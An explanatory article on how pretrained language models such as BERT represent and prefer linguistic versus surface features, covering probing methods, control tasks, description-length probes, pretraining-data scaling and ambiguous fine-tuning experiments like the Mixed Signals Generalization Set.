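# Feature learning and feature preference in pretrained language models

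## Representing a feature and preferring it

Feature learning is the process by which a language model learns to represent some property of text, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective. Feature preference is the model's tendency, when it learns a new task, to rely on one property rather than another when the training examples fit both. A model can represent a feature without preferring it. For example, it may carry enough information to tell adjectives from nouns but, when trained to sort sentences into two classes, sort them by whether they contain the word "the". The practical worry is that such a model does well while the easy cue predicts the right class and fails when it no longer does. "Preference" is a technical term for which rule training tends to produce, and does not imply that the model has wishes.

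### Transformers, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. After "The chef tasted the", a good one gives "soup" a high probability and "of" a very low one. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from other positions to each vector, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. A feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer of the stack, a final layer converts the result into probabilities for words. The intermediate vectors are called the model's activations, and researchers study them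 to learn what the model represents.

The model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how the layers transform their input. Pretraining sets these numbers. The model predicts a word, then an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. This repeats billions of times. The model is never told what an adjective is, and it learns whatever grammar it does because grammar helps to predict words.

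Many of the foundational experiments on feature preference used BERT or a close relative. *BERT* (2018) introduced the model and replaced next-word prediction with a masking task, in which the model predicts randomly hidden words from the context on both sides. The smaller of its two versions is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters (*Evaluating Language Model Finetuning Techniques for Low-resource Languages*, 2019).

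Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a specific task. To train a pretrained network to label sentences 1 or 0, for example, a researcher adds one small layer on top that turns the network's output into a choice between the two labels, then trains on labelled examples. In *BERT*, this training changes all the pretrained parameters as well as those of the new layer. Fine-tuning can therefore alter the network's representations, and a feature that was weakly represented after pretraining may become clearer.

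### Why examples never settle the rule

Here, a feature is a property that a sentence has or lacks. Containing the word "the" is a surface feature, which a simple text search can detect. Containing an adjective is a linguistic feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the pair "Lincoln was tall" and "Lincoln was president". Only the first has an adjective, and recognizing this requires knowing the word classes, because the position and spelling of the last word don't reveal it. Other linguistic features depend on sentence structure. "Cats who eat mice are purring" and "Cats who are eating mice purr" both contain a word in *-ing*, but it is the main verb only in the first. Surface features are defined by the string, and aren't necessarily easy for a model. A transformer that reads pieces of words may have to learn something even to count words or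 detect capital letters.

Now suppose someone fine-tunes a model on the first four sentences below and then shows it the fifth without a label.

| Sentence | Label | Contains an adjective | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tall nurse sang. | 1 | yes | yes |
| A nurse sang. | 0 | no | no |
| The dog was hungry. | 1 | yes | yes |
| A dog barked. | 0 | no | no |
| A tall nurse sang. | ? | yes | no |

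The rules "label 1 if there is an adjective" and "label 1 if there is a *the*" both fit the four training sentences perfectly, so the training set is ambiguous between them. The fifth sentence is a disambiguating example. The adjective rule labels it 1 and the *the* rule labels it 0, so the model's answer is evidence of which rule its behaviour follows.

It is evidence about that pair of rules only. The training sentences also fit "label 1 if there are more than three words", and the fifth sentence, which has four, cannot separate this rule from the adjective rule. "A nurse sang a song" could, because it has five words and no adjective. More data rules out more candidates but never leaves just one, because for any rule that fits all the training examples, another rule that differs from it only on one unseen sentence fits them equally well. With *k* unseen sentences and two possible labels,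 there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> labellings consistent with the data, or 1,024 for ten sentences. Language has no longest sentence, so the number of unseen sentences has no limit, and as Warstadt and colleagues note, any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many decision functions.

The same argument shows why a learner must favour some rules over others. For every consistent rule that labels the unseen sentence 1, there is a counterpart that labels it 0. A learner that treated all consistent rules alike would have no basis for choosing either label, and so could not generalize. The learner's tendency to favour some rules is its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins take their definition from Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than their consistency with the examples. The term is not pejorative. An inductive bias may exclude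 some rules altogether or merely rank them, and it may come from the network's design or from earlier learning, such as pretraining. A pretrained network starts fine-tuning with different parameters from a randomly initialized one, so the two can learn different rules from the same four sentences.

Linguists knew of this problem long before language models existed. Warstadt's lecture slides, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, illustrate it with English questions. A child who hears "The zebra does chuckle" and "Does the zebra chuckle?" could conclude that English speakers form questions by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work here, but they give different results for "The man who has gone has seen the cat", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Has the man who gone has seen the cat?" Adults always end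 up with the main-clause rule, which depends on sentence structure. Some researchers infer that the bias towards structure must be innate, because children hear almost no sentences that distinguish the two rules. Others reply that the rest of the language supplies plenty of indirect evidence for structure. Researchers can use pretrained models to test whether exposure to text can produce such a bias in some learner, though not whether children acquire it that way.

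### Three claims about a model and a feature

A model represents a feature, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, if a researcher can recover that feature from the model. The researcher can do this with a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the feature from the model's activations, or by showing that the model quickly learns the feature as a label. The model causally uses the feature if its current computation depends on it, so that removing or altering the information changes the output, for instance from "run" to "runs". Preference is about which feature the model will follow after fine-tuning on examples that fit more than one, such as "the subject is plural" and "the sentence contains *the*".

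A model can represent a feature without using it. This can happen through correlation. The activations have to carry a good deal of information about which words are in the sentence, and word identity largely predicts word class, so a probe may recover "adjective" from what amounts to the word "tall". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes checking this by reconstructing the activations from features. If grammatical labels add nothing to the reconstruction once word identity is available, then they were easy to read off only as a by-product. A model can also use information that it represents, but very little. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, in experiments on reasoning problems, removing a part of the activations that carried information about whether answers were correct changed only 1.5% of the models' predictions. The average rose to 5.5% on 224 problems that at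 least 10 of the 14 models had answered correctly, so the information had a small effect on predictions.

Some philosophers would not call such unused information a representation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Yetman and Williams for the view that a representation must play a causal role in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and that the system must exploit it. This definition is reasonable, but it turns the claim that a model represents a feature into a version of the claim that it prefers the feature. Probing studies need the weaker sense, in which a feature is represented if it can be recovered.

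What would causal use look like? *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a candidate in a sentence that opens "the dogs that the woman sees". An early component of the activations, which appears to mark plural subject nouns, responds to "dogs". It affects a component several layers later that is active on "sees" and helps to select a plural verb for what follows, even though the nearest noun, "woman", is singular. (Work of this sort calls the components themselves "features", which invites confusion with properties of sentences.)

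A common test is steering, in which a researcher pushes a component up or down and watches the output. A strong effect does not necessarily show how much the model depends on the component in ordinary use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats such an effect as a sign that the model actively exploits the component. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reproduced a strong steering effect for components associated with whether a model recognizes a name, which influence whether it declines to answer. But when the experimenters exchanged the components' values between paired natural inputs, single components accounted for only a small fraction of the ordinary difference in declining.

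A model can also use a feature causally without preferring it. It may rely on grammatical number every time it predicts a verb and then, on a new classification task, learn to rely on the word "the". The computation linking subject to verb can remain intact while the new layer uses a different feature. The converse is also possible, since a feature that plays little part in word prediction could become the basis of a new classifier. The three claims therefore can't be ranked so that each implies the one below it.

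Preference does, however, depend on representation. If a model cannot tell sentences with adjectives from sentences without them, its adoption of the "the" rule reflects that inability and is not evidence of which rule it would favour if both were available. Warstadt and colleagues therefore call the acquisition of linguistic features a prerequisite for a linguistic bias, and compare two features only in models that can learn each of them separately. They dropped one candidate feature, whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, because in early trials only one of their models could learn it even when the labels were unambiguous. But fine-tuning changes the whole network and could in principle build a feature that pretraining had left out, so a test of preference requires only that the model can learn to use both features during fine-tuning.

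### The puzzle of 2019 and 2020

Around 2019 and 2020, two bodies of research on models such as BERT seemed to contradict each other. Studies with probes repeatedly found rich grammatical structure in the activations, but fine-tuned models repeatedly behaved as though that structure were missing when tested on challenge sets, which are test examples where a shallow rule gives the wrong answer. For example, probes recovered who does what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT classified "The lawyer followed the judge" as implying "The judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words.

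The probing and challenge-set results are consistent if the probes measured whether models represented a feature and the challenge sets measured how they used it after fine-tuning. This does not explain why training would leave an available feature unused, a question addressed explicitly in two papers written at about the same time. Warstadt and colleagues distinguished learning to extract a linguistic feature from acquiring a bias towards using it in generalization, and set out to track each as the amount of pretraining grows. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why a model would favour a weak feature over a stronger one when both are extractable and the training data justify both. They hypothesized that the outcome depends on how easily each feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning examples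 provide against the weaker one.

Both papers describe models as "using" a feature, which can mislead. Lovering and colleagues say a model uses a feature when its predictions agree with that feature, and they explicitly make no causal argument. A classifier that answers 1 for "A tall nurse sang" has behaved as the adjective rule requires, but a classifier that counts words would give the same answer.

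## What probes show about represented features

Most of the evidence that pretrained models represent grammar comes from probes. But a high probe score may not reflect what is in the model's activations. A probe is itself a trained model, and it can score well by learning the task from its own training examples or by using information that was already plain in the input. We can treat probes as measuring representation and challenge sets as measuring use only if probe scores do reflect the activations.

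### How a probe works

To test whether BERT represents word classes, a researcher can start with a corpus in which annotators have marked the class of every word, such as the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English sentences. She runs the sentences through BERT and stores the vector that one layer produces for each word. Each vector, paired with its word's class, is a training example for the probe.

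The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector **h** by a matrix *A* and adds a vector of constants *b* to get one score per tag, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to make the annotated tags more probable. BERT's own parameters stay frozen, so training the probe can't build a feature into the activations, as fine-tuning could. The researcher then runs new sentences through BERT and counts how often the probe's most probable tag matches the annotation. Some researchers use probes with one or two hidden layers, because a property might be present in a form that no linear probe can detect.

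Researchers can also limit the probe's input. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney et al., 2019) introduced edge probing, in which the probe receives only the vectors for one or two marked stretches of a sentence. For "I am not sure how reliable that is", it might receive the vectors for "I" and "sure" and have to predict the grammatical relation between them. Any information it uses about the other words must come from those two vectors. Comparing the results with those from word vectors that ignore context shows how much context contributes beyond the words themselves.

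### Parse trees in BERT's activations

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for entire parse trees. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away. If the model had embedded the tree in its activations, distances between word vectors might mirror these link counts.

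Raw distances need not mirror them, because the vectors carry a great deal besides syntax. The structural probe therefore learns a single matrix *B*, the same for every sentence, that maps the vectors into a new space. Training chooses *B* so that the squared distance

‖*B*(**h**<sub>*i*</sub> − **h**<sub>*j*</sub>)‖²

comes as close as possible to the number of links between words *i* and *j*, over all pairs of words in the annotated sentences. To recover the tree of a new sentence, the researchers compute every distance and join the words by the set of links with the smallest total length. According to Oliver's Notes, a personal website, this recovered 79.8% of the correct links on the Penn Treebank test set from the seventh layer of the smaller BERT, and 82.5% from the fifteenth layer of the larger one.

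Hewitt and Manning found no comparable matrix for their baselines, which included the context-free word vectors at the bottom of ELMo, a slightly older pretrained network with two further layers that add context. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Hewitt also put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close together in the transformed space, although the reconstructed trees contained errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. A probe can establish that a model encodes syntax in a way that this probe can extract, which Hewitt calls a proxy for whether the model learned syntax.

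### Probes that learn the task themselves

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learns rather than from the language model's representations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used labels that no language model could have learned. They assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, roughly in proportion to how often each tag occurs. The word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "ran", for example, might be a determiner in every sentence. A probe can predict such tags only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, referred to here as a random-label task. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

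On the first contextual layer of ELMo, the results were as follows, in percent (selectivity in percentage points):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it could memorize nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the usual technique for restraining probes, did not reliably help. Narrower hidden layers and penalties on large weights helped, but only at some settings.

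A probe with low selectivity could have reached its score by memorizing, so its result leaves open whether the model represents the feature. Selectivity can also change how a comparison between layers should be interpreted. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method to build a random-label task for part-of-speech tagging.

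### What an untrained network already provides

Testing a probe on random labels detects memorization, but not whether a feature was already in the input. An experiment on arithmetic isolates this problem because the source of each feature is known exactly. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. The model reads the digits of *n* and writes the digits of the result.

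She then fitted linear probes to the encoder, the half of the network that reads the input, in a model that worked in base 8. She fitted the same probes to the raw input digits and to an encoder with random, untrained parameters. This table gives the proportion of correct predictions for two of the features:

| Representation | Remainder of *n* after division by 16 | First digit of the result |
|---|---|---|
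| Input digits | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

In base 8, the last two digits of a number determine its remainder after division by 16, much as the last two digits of a decimal number determine its remainder after division by 100. A probe can therefore read the remainder from any representation that keeps the digits in order, so a perfect score on the trained encoder is not evidence of learning. A probe trained on random labels scored at chance on every representation, so a check for memorization would not have revealed this problem. By contrast, the first digit of the result depends on several digits together. The trained encoder scores higher than the untrained one on this digit, and only that margin can be attributed to training. The untrained encoder still beats the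 raw digits by more than 24 percentage points, presumably because its random layers combine digits in ways that a linear probe can use.

The same pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Probes on an untrained copy recovered the remainder after division by 16, and one similar feature, with accuracy between 0.73 and 0.94. Accuracy reached 1.00 by step 1,000 of pretraining.

In a similar comparison for grammar, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced everything above them with random matrices. On the edge-probing task of naming the grammatical relation between two words, accuracy was 80.9% with the word vectors alone, 90.3% with the first random layer and 94.0% with the first trained layer. So 9.4 of the 13.1 points that context added were available without training the layers that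 supply it. A random layer still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, which helps a lot on this task. It helps much less with naming the type of a phrase, where the corresponding accuracies were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%. Without the untrained baseline, we couldn't tell that pretraining contributes less to the 94.0% than to the 86.4%.

### Counting the effort in bits

Accuracy also doesn't measure how difficult a feature is for a probe to learn. Probes for two features may both reach 97% accuracy, one after a hundred training examples and the other after a million. Voita and Titov quantified this difference by treating probing as a compression problem.

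Suppose a sender has both the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, an efficient code uses −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits for that label. A label with probability ½ takes 1 bit, one with probability ¼ takes 2, and one with probability 1 takes none. Ordinary probe training minimizes the total number of bits, so a better probe gives a shorter message.

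However, the receiver does not start with a trained probe, so the total number of bits sent, called the description length, must include those needed to describe the probe as well as the labels. Otherwise, a probe that had memorized a million arbitrary tags would make the labels seem to require few bits, when the information was actually stored in the probe's parameters.

The online code does this without ever sending the parameters. Sender and receiver agree in advance on the form of the probe, its random starting point and its training procedure. They divide the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first block with no help from a probe, at log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits per label when there are *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the second. They retrain on the first two blocks together, encode the third, and continue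 to the end. If *t*<sub>1</sub> is the number of labels in the first block, *S* the number of blocks and *p<sub>i</sub>* the probe trained on the first *i* blocks, the total is

*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i*=1…*S*−1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*(labels in block *i* + 1, given their activations).

Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 300 and 500, and suppose that two features produce these average costs:

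| Block | Labels | Harder feature | Easier feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 2 | 100 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 bits | 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits |
| 3 | 300 | 300 × 0.4 = 120 bits | 300 × 0.02 = 6 bits |
| 4 | 500 | 500 × 0.1 = 50 bits | 500 × 0.01 = 5 bits |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 bits | 121 bits |

Without a probe, encoding either set of labels would take 1,000 bits. Both probes can end with near-perfect accuracy, since a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.93 is always right and encodes each label in about 0.1 bits. But the probe for the easier feature is down to 0.1 bits per label after 100 examples, while the other needs 500.

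Voita and Titov also tried a second method, the variational code, which charges for the probe directly. It adds the cost of describing the probe's parameters to the cost of the labels, and parameters that need little precision are cheap to describe. If α is a distribution over parameters that both sides agree on beforehand and β is the distribution after training, the total is

*L* = KL(β ‖ α) − E<sub>β</sub>[Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(label given activation)],

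where the first term measures how far training had to move the parameters away from the agreed starting distribution, and the second is the expected cost of the labels. As a by-product, this method deletes units that the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 33 and 49 of them for real part-of-speech tags, and 214 and 137 for random ones.

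The two codes agreed closely, and both showed that the real tags were better represented than the random ones. On those same word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy made the random tags look better represented. The online code needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, it needed 96 and 515. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the word vectors with ten probe designs, and accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten.

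Probes that measure description length still need an untrained baseline. For phrase types, the description length was 1,149 kilobits with ELMo's word vectors, 1,081 with the first random layer and 570 with the first trained layer, so nearly all the saving came from training. For grammatical relations the figures were 175, 106 and 74, so about two-thirds of the saving was already present with the random layer. A short code means that a feature is easy to extract from the activations, whether or not training made it so. Ease of extraction is useful to know when a feature will compete with another during fine-tuning, and Lovering and colleagues use description length to measure it.

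### Reconstructing activations from features

The remaining confound is that word class correlates with word identity. *Beyond Decodability* addresses this with an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from a list of features, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does.

For each token, the researchers assembled a block of syntactic features, including word class, grammatical relation and depth in the parse tree, and a block of lexical features, for which they used a standard set of context-free word vectors. They fitted a linear regression to predict the activations from both blocks and recorded the share of variance it left unexplained. They then removed one block, refitted the regression, and took the increase in unexplained variance as that block's contribution beyond the other's.

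In BERT, removing the syntactic block raised the unexplained variance at every layer, although removing the lexical block raised it more. The researchers conclude that word identity does not fully account for the syntax that probes find. This is probably right, but the test does not cleanly separate syntax from other information. The syntactic block also contains the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, which are surface features, and BERT receives each token's position as part of its input. The lexical block is a poor proxy for word identity, since a linear classifier recovered word class from it only 62.8% of the time. Some of the variance attributed to syntax could therefore come from position, or from facts about individual words that the lexical block left out.

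The number of dimensions in a feature block also affects its measured contribution. When the researchers compressed the lexical block from 100 dimensions to 25 in a test on a speech model, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original on average. They therefore advise caution in ranking different kinds of features, and put more trust in comparisons of the same feature across models.

The encoding probe estimates how much of a representation each feature accounts for, which an ordinary probe's accuracy does not show. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, speech sounds could still be decoded from the top layers well above the baseline rate. Yet removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe barely changed its reconstruction of those layers, which speaker identity explained almost completely. Speech sounds therefore accounted for little of the representation. A feature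 that explains little of the variance may still play a large role in the computation, but the encoding probe cannot test this because it observes the activations without altering them.

### How representation grows with pretraining data

With these precautions, probes can track when a feature appears. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) studied RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, at different amounts of pretraining. They used twelve models, three each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, along with the public version, trained on about 30 billion. Three untrained copies served as the baseline, so any gain over them had to come from the representations, not the probe.

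The team measured each model in four ways. They trained ordinary probes on ten edge-probing tasks and computed description lengths for the same tasks. They also tested, without a probe, whether the models assigned higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ by a single edit. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on five language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

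Probe accuracy rose steeply and then flattened. The team estimated that fewer than 20 million words were enough for 90% of the attainable improvement, and about 10 million were enough for syntactic tasks. Most curves were nearly flat at 100 million. Results on the sentence pairs were similar. At 100 million words the models were within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and the remaining 30 billion words added only 6 points. The models learned subject-verb agreement mostly between 1 and 10 million words, but needed up to 100 million for questions and other constructions that link distant parts of a sentence. They never mastered some contrasts involving quantifiers, such as "more than two" against "at least two" after "nobody".

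SuperGLUE behaved quite differently. On most of its tasks the fastest improvement came after 1 billion words, and with one possible exception the scores showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion. The gap between the curves is therefore a factor of a hundred or more in data. (The published version of *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, from 2021, adds a fifth kind of evaluation and reaches the same conclusion, with 10 to 100 million words enough for most of the grammatical and semantic features.)

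Zhang and colleagues rescaled most scores so that the worst model on each task counted as 0 and the best as 1, so a flat curve shows that a model is close to the best one tested, but not necessarily close to perfect. The late rise on SuperGLUE may also depend on how the models were trained. They cite an earlier study in which T5, another transformer, performed about as well on downstream tasks when trained on about 500 million words as on 34 billion. That study kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated the smaller datasets, so the number of passes over the text may matter as much as the amount of unique text.

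Zhang and colleagues had expected description length to improve later than accuracy, on the theory that pretraining first makes a feature present and then makes it accessible. The two curves looked much the same, but the team doesn't take this as a refutation, because the total description length mostly followed the loss of the fully trained probe and so revealed little about how much effort it took to extract the feature. They also couldn't rely on just the part of the code that describes the probe, because it was generally smallest for untrained models, where the probe learned so little that there was hardly anything to describe.

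Zhang and colleagues think common-sense knowledge explains a large part of why models that already represent so much grammar keep improving for another 30 billion words. Performance on one of their ten probing tasks, which requires such knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, improved noticeably only between 1 and 30 billion words. But they also consider that a model may encode a feature long before it can use that feature in a practical task. Probing curves can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict early representation and late success. Distinguishing them requires a task for which the model already has every feature it needs, and the only open question is which one it will follow.

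## Testing preference with ambiguous training data

Researchers can test which of two features a model prefers by training it on ambiguous examples and then testing it on disambiguating ones. Warstadt and colleagues built 20 such tasks, each for a different pair of features, and named the dataset the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS (pronounced "messages").

### Experiments that withhold the deciding evidence

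The design goes back to an experiment on people. Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, taught 22 English-speaking students an invented language game that turned [k] into "ch" and [g] into "j" at the start of some words. One group heard the change only before the vowel of "cape", so a nonsense word like "kay-na" became "chay-na", and the other group heard it only before the vowel of "keep". Neither group heard [k] or [g] before the other group's vowel. The students heard 32 examples, eight of which contained the change. After a short break, they gave their own responses to 80 words, including some with [k] or [g] before the other group's vowel.

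The examples were consistent with the change applying before one vowel or before both. Students who had learned it before the "cape" vowel made it 34% of the time before each vowel. Students who had learned it before the "keep" vowel made it 48% of the time there, but only about 13% of the time before the "cape" vowel. Languages show the same asymmetry, since those that make this change before the "cape" vowel generally make it before the "keep" vowel too, but not the reverse. Wilson attributes the asymmetry to a bias towards changes between similar sounds, because listeners mistake [k] for "ch" more easily before the "keep" vowel.

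He named his procedure the poverty of the stimulus method because the experimenter withholds the evidence that would determine the rule. He also noted that adults bring knowledge to the game that the experiment did not supply. Researchers who test pretrained models want to study this kind of prior knowledge.

Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, applied the method to the larger version of BERT. For each of four tasks, they generated 10,000 training sentences that fitted both a structural rule and a linear rule, which refers only to word order. In one task, BERT had to separate good questions such as "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" from bad ones such as "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" The good question moves "has" to the front of the statement "The man who is going has seen the cat", where "has" is both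 the auxiliary of the main clause (the structural rule) and the last auxiliary (the linear rule).

Warstadt and Bowman moved the relative clause to the end in the test sentences, as in "The man has seen the cat who is going". Fronting the main-clause auxiliary now gives "Has the man seen the cat who is going?", while fronting the last auxiliary gives "Is the man has seen the cat who going?" They fine-tuned BERT 20 times on each task, changing only the random starting values of the classification layer. They counted a test pair as correct if the classifier labelled both sentences as the structural rule requires, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

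| Task | Structural rule | Linear rule | Test pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The main-clause auxiliary moves to the front | The last auxiliary moves to the front | Over 99% in all 20 runs |
| Reflexives | "Himself" matches a noun in the right structural position | "Himself" matches some earlier noun | Median over 92%, but about 50% in some runs |
| Tense | The verb of the embedded clause is in the past | The first verb is in the past | Median over 99%, with two runs between 75% and 90% |
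| "Any" | A negation stands in the right structural position | A negation comes earlier | Median about 0%, maximum 32% |

The tense task is the clearest test of preference. BERT could have learned during pretraining which questions and reflexives are grammatical, and the classifier may have used that knowledge. Pretraining gave BERT no comparable incentive to sort sentences by the tense of an embedded verb, so for this task it had to learn a new rule from ambiguous examples.

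In six of the 20 runs for "any", the classifier labelled the test sentences consistently but followed neither of the two rules that the researchers had in mind. It grouped together the sentences with "any" near the end. In these sentences "any" is also in the main clause, so this rule could be either linear or structural.

The same problem affects the three successes, because an unnoticed surface rule might happen to agree with the structural one. Warstadt and Bowman ruled out one such rule by varying the word after "who", but concede that the design can never establish which rule BERT adopted. They roughly estimate the chance of a coincidence by assuming that a surface rule is equally likely to produce any of the four ways of labelling a test pair. It would then match the structural rule with probability 1/4 on each task, and the probability of at least three matches in four tasks would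 be 4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256, or about 5%. The estimate also assumes that the tasks are independent, and neither assumption is well supported.

They also had no baseline without pretraining, so they cited experiments by McCoy, Frank and Linzen instead. In those experiments, five of six network designs without substantial pretraining favoured a linear rule for questions, but the networks had to produce the questions rather than judge them. They did not separately check that BERT could learn each linear rule. MSGS added that check and included models pretrained on different amounts of text.

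### Four linguistic and five surface features

MSGS contains nine features:

| Feature | Label 1 if | Example of 1 | Example of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Linguistic* | | | |
| Morphology | There is an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Syntactic category | There is an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Syntactic construction | The sentence has the control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
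| Syntactic position | The main verb ends in *-ing* | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| *Surface* | | | |
| Absolute position | The first word is "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Length | The sentence has more than *n* words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Lexical content | The sentence contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
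| Relative position | "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Orthography | The sentence is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

"Sue is eager to sleep" is an example of the control construction (which is unrelated to control tasks), and eagerness is a property of Sue. "Sue is likely to sleep" is an example of the raising construction, and likelihood is a property of the whole event of Sue sleeping. The two sentences have the same sequence of word classes, so a model can tell them apart only if it knows how "eager" and "likely" differ.

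Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks. There are also nine control tasks, one per feature, in which the labels follow that feature with no competing feature. Each ambiguous task has 50,000 sentences and each control task has 30,000, but each run trains on only 10,000.

A program generated all the sentences by filling templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Some are absurd, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". Warstadt and colleagues argue that none of their features depends on whether a sentence is plausible, so the absurdity should not mislead a model that encodes those features. They also made sure every word stem appeared in all of their pretraining data.

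A greater danger is that a classifier memorizes the templates, so the training and test sentences come from different ones. Where a feature depends on knowing particular words, those words differ too. The irregular verbs, adjectives, and words like "eager" and "likely" in the test sentences never appear during fine-tuning. The exception is the *-ing* verbs of the syntactic-position task, which can appear in both training and test sentences.

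### One complete set of sentences

The program builds the ambiguous tasks in sets of eight sentences, which cover every combination of three yes-or-no choices: whether the linguistic feature is present, whether the surface feature is present, and whether the sentence uses a training template or a test template. This set pairs syntactic position with lexical content:

| Purpose | Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* | Contains "the" |
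|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | 1 | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | 0 | 0 |
| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | 1 | 0 |
| Inoculation | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | 0 | 1 |
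| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | 1 | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | 1 | 1 |
| Auxiliary | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | 0 | 0 |

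Both training sentences contain exactly one verb in *-ing*, so a classifier can't separate them by that ending alone. It can separate them by whether the *-ing* verb is the main verb, as "hating" is and "destroying" is not, or by whether the sentence contains "the".

The two rules give different labels for the test sentences. The first sentence belongs to class 1 because its main verb is "impressing", but it has no "the", so a classifier that relies on "the" will predict 0. That classifier will predict 1 for the second sentence, although its main verb, "impressed", puts it in class 0. The rules also give different labels for the inoculation sentences, but these use the training templates. Researchers can add a few of them to the training data to give the model evidence for the linguistic rule.

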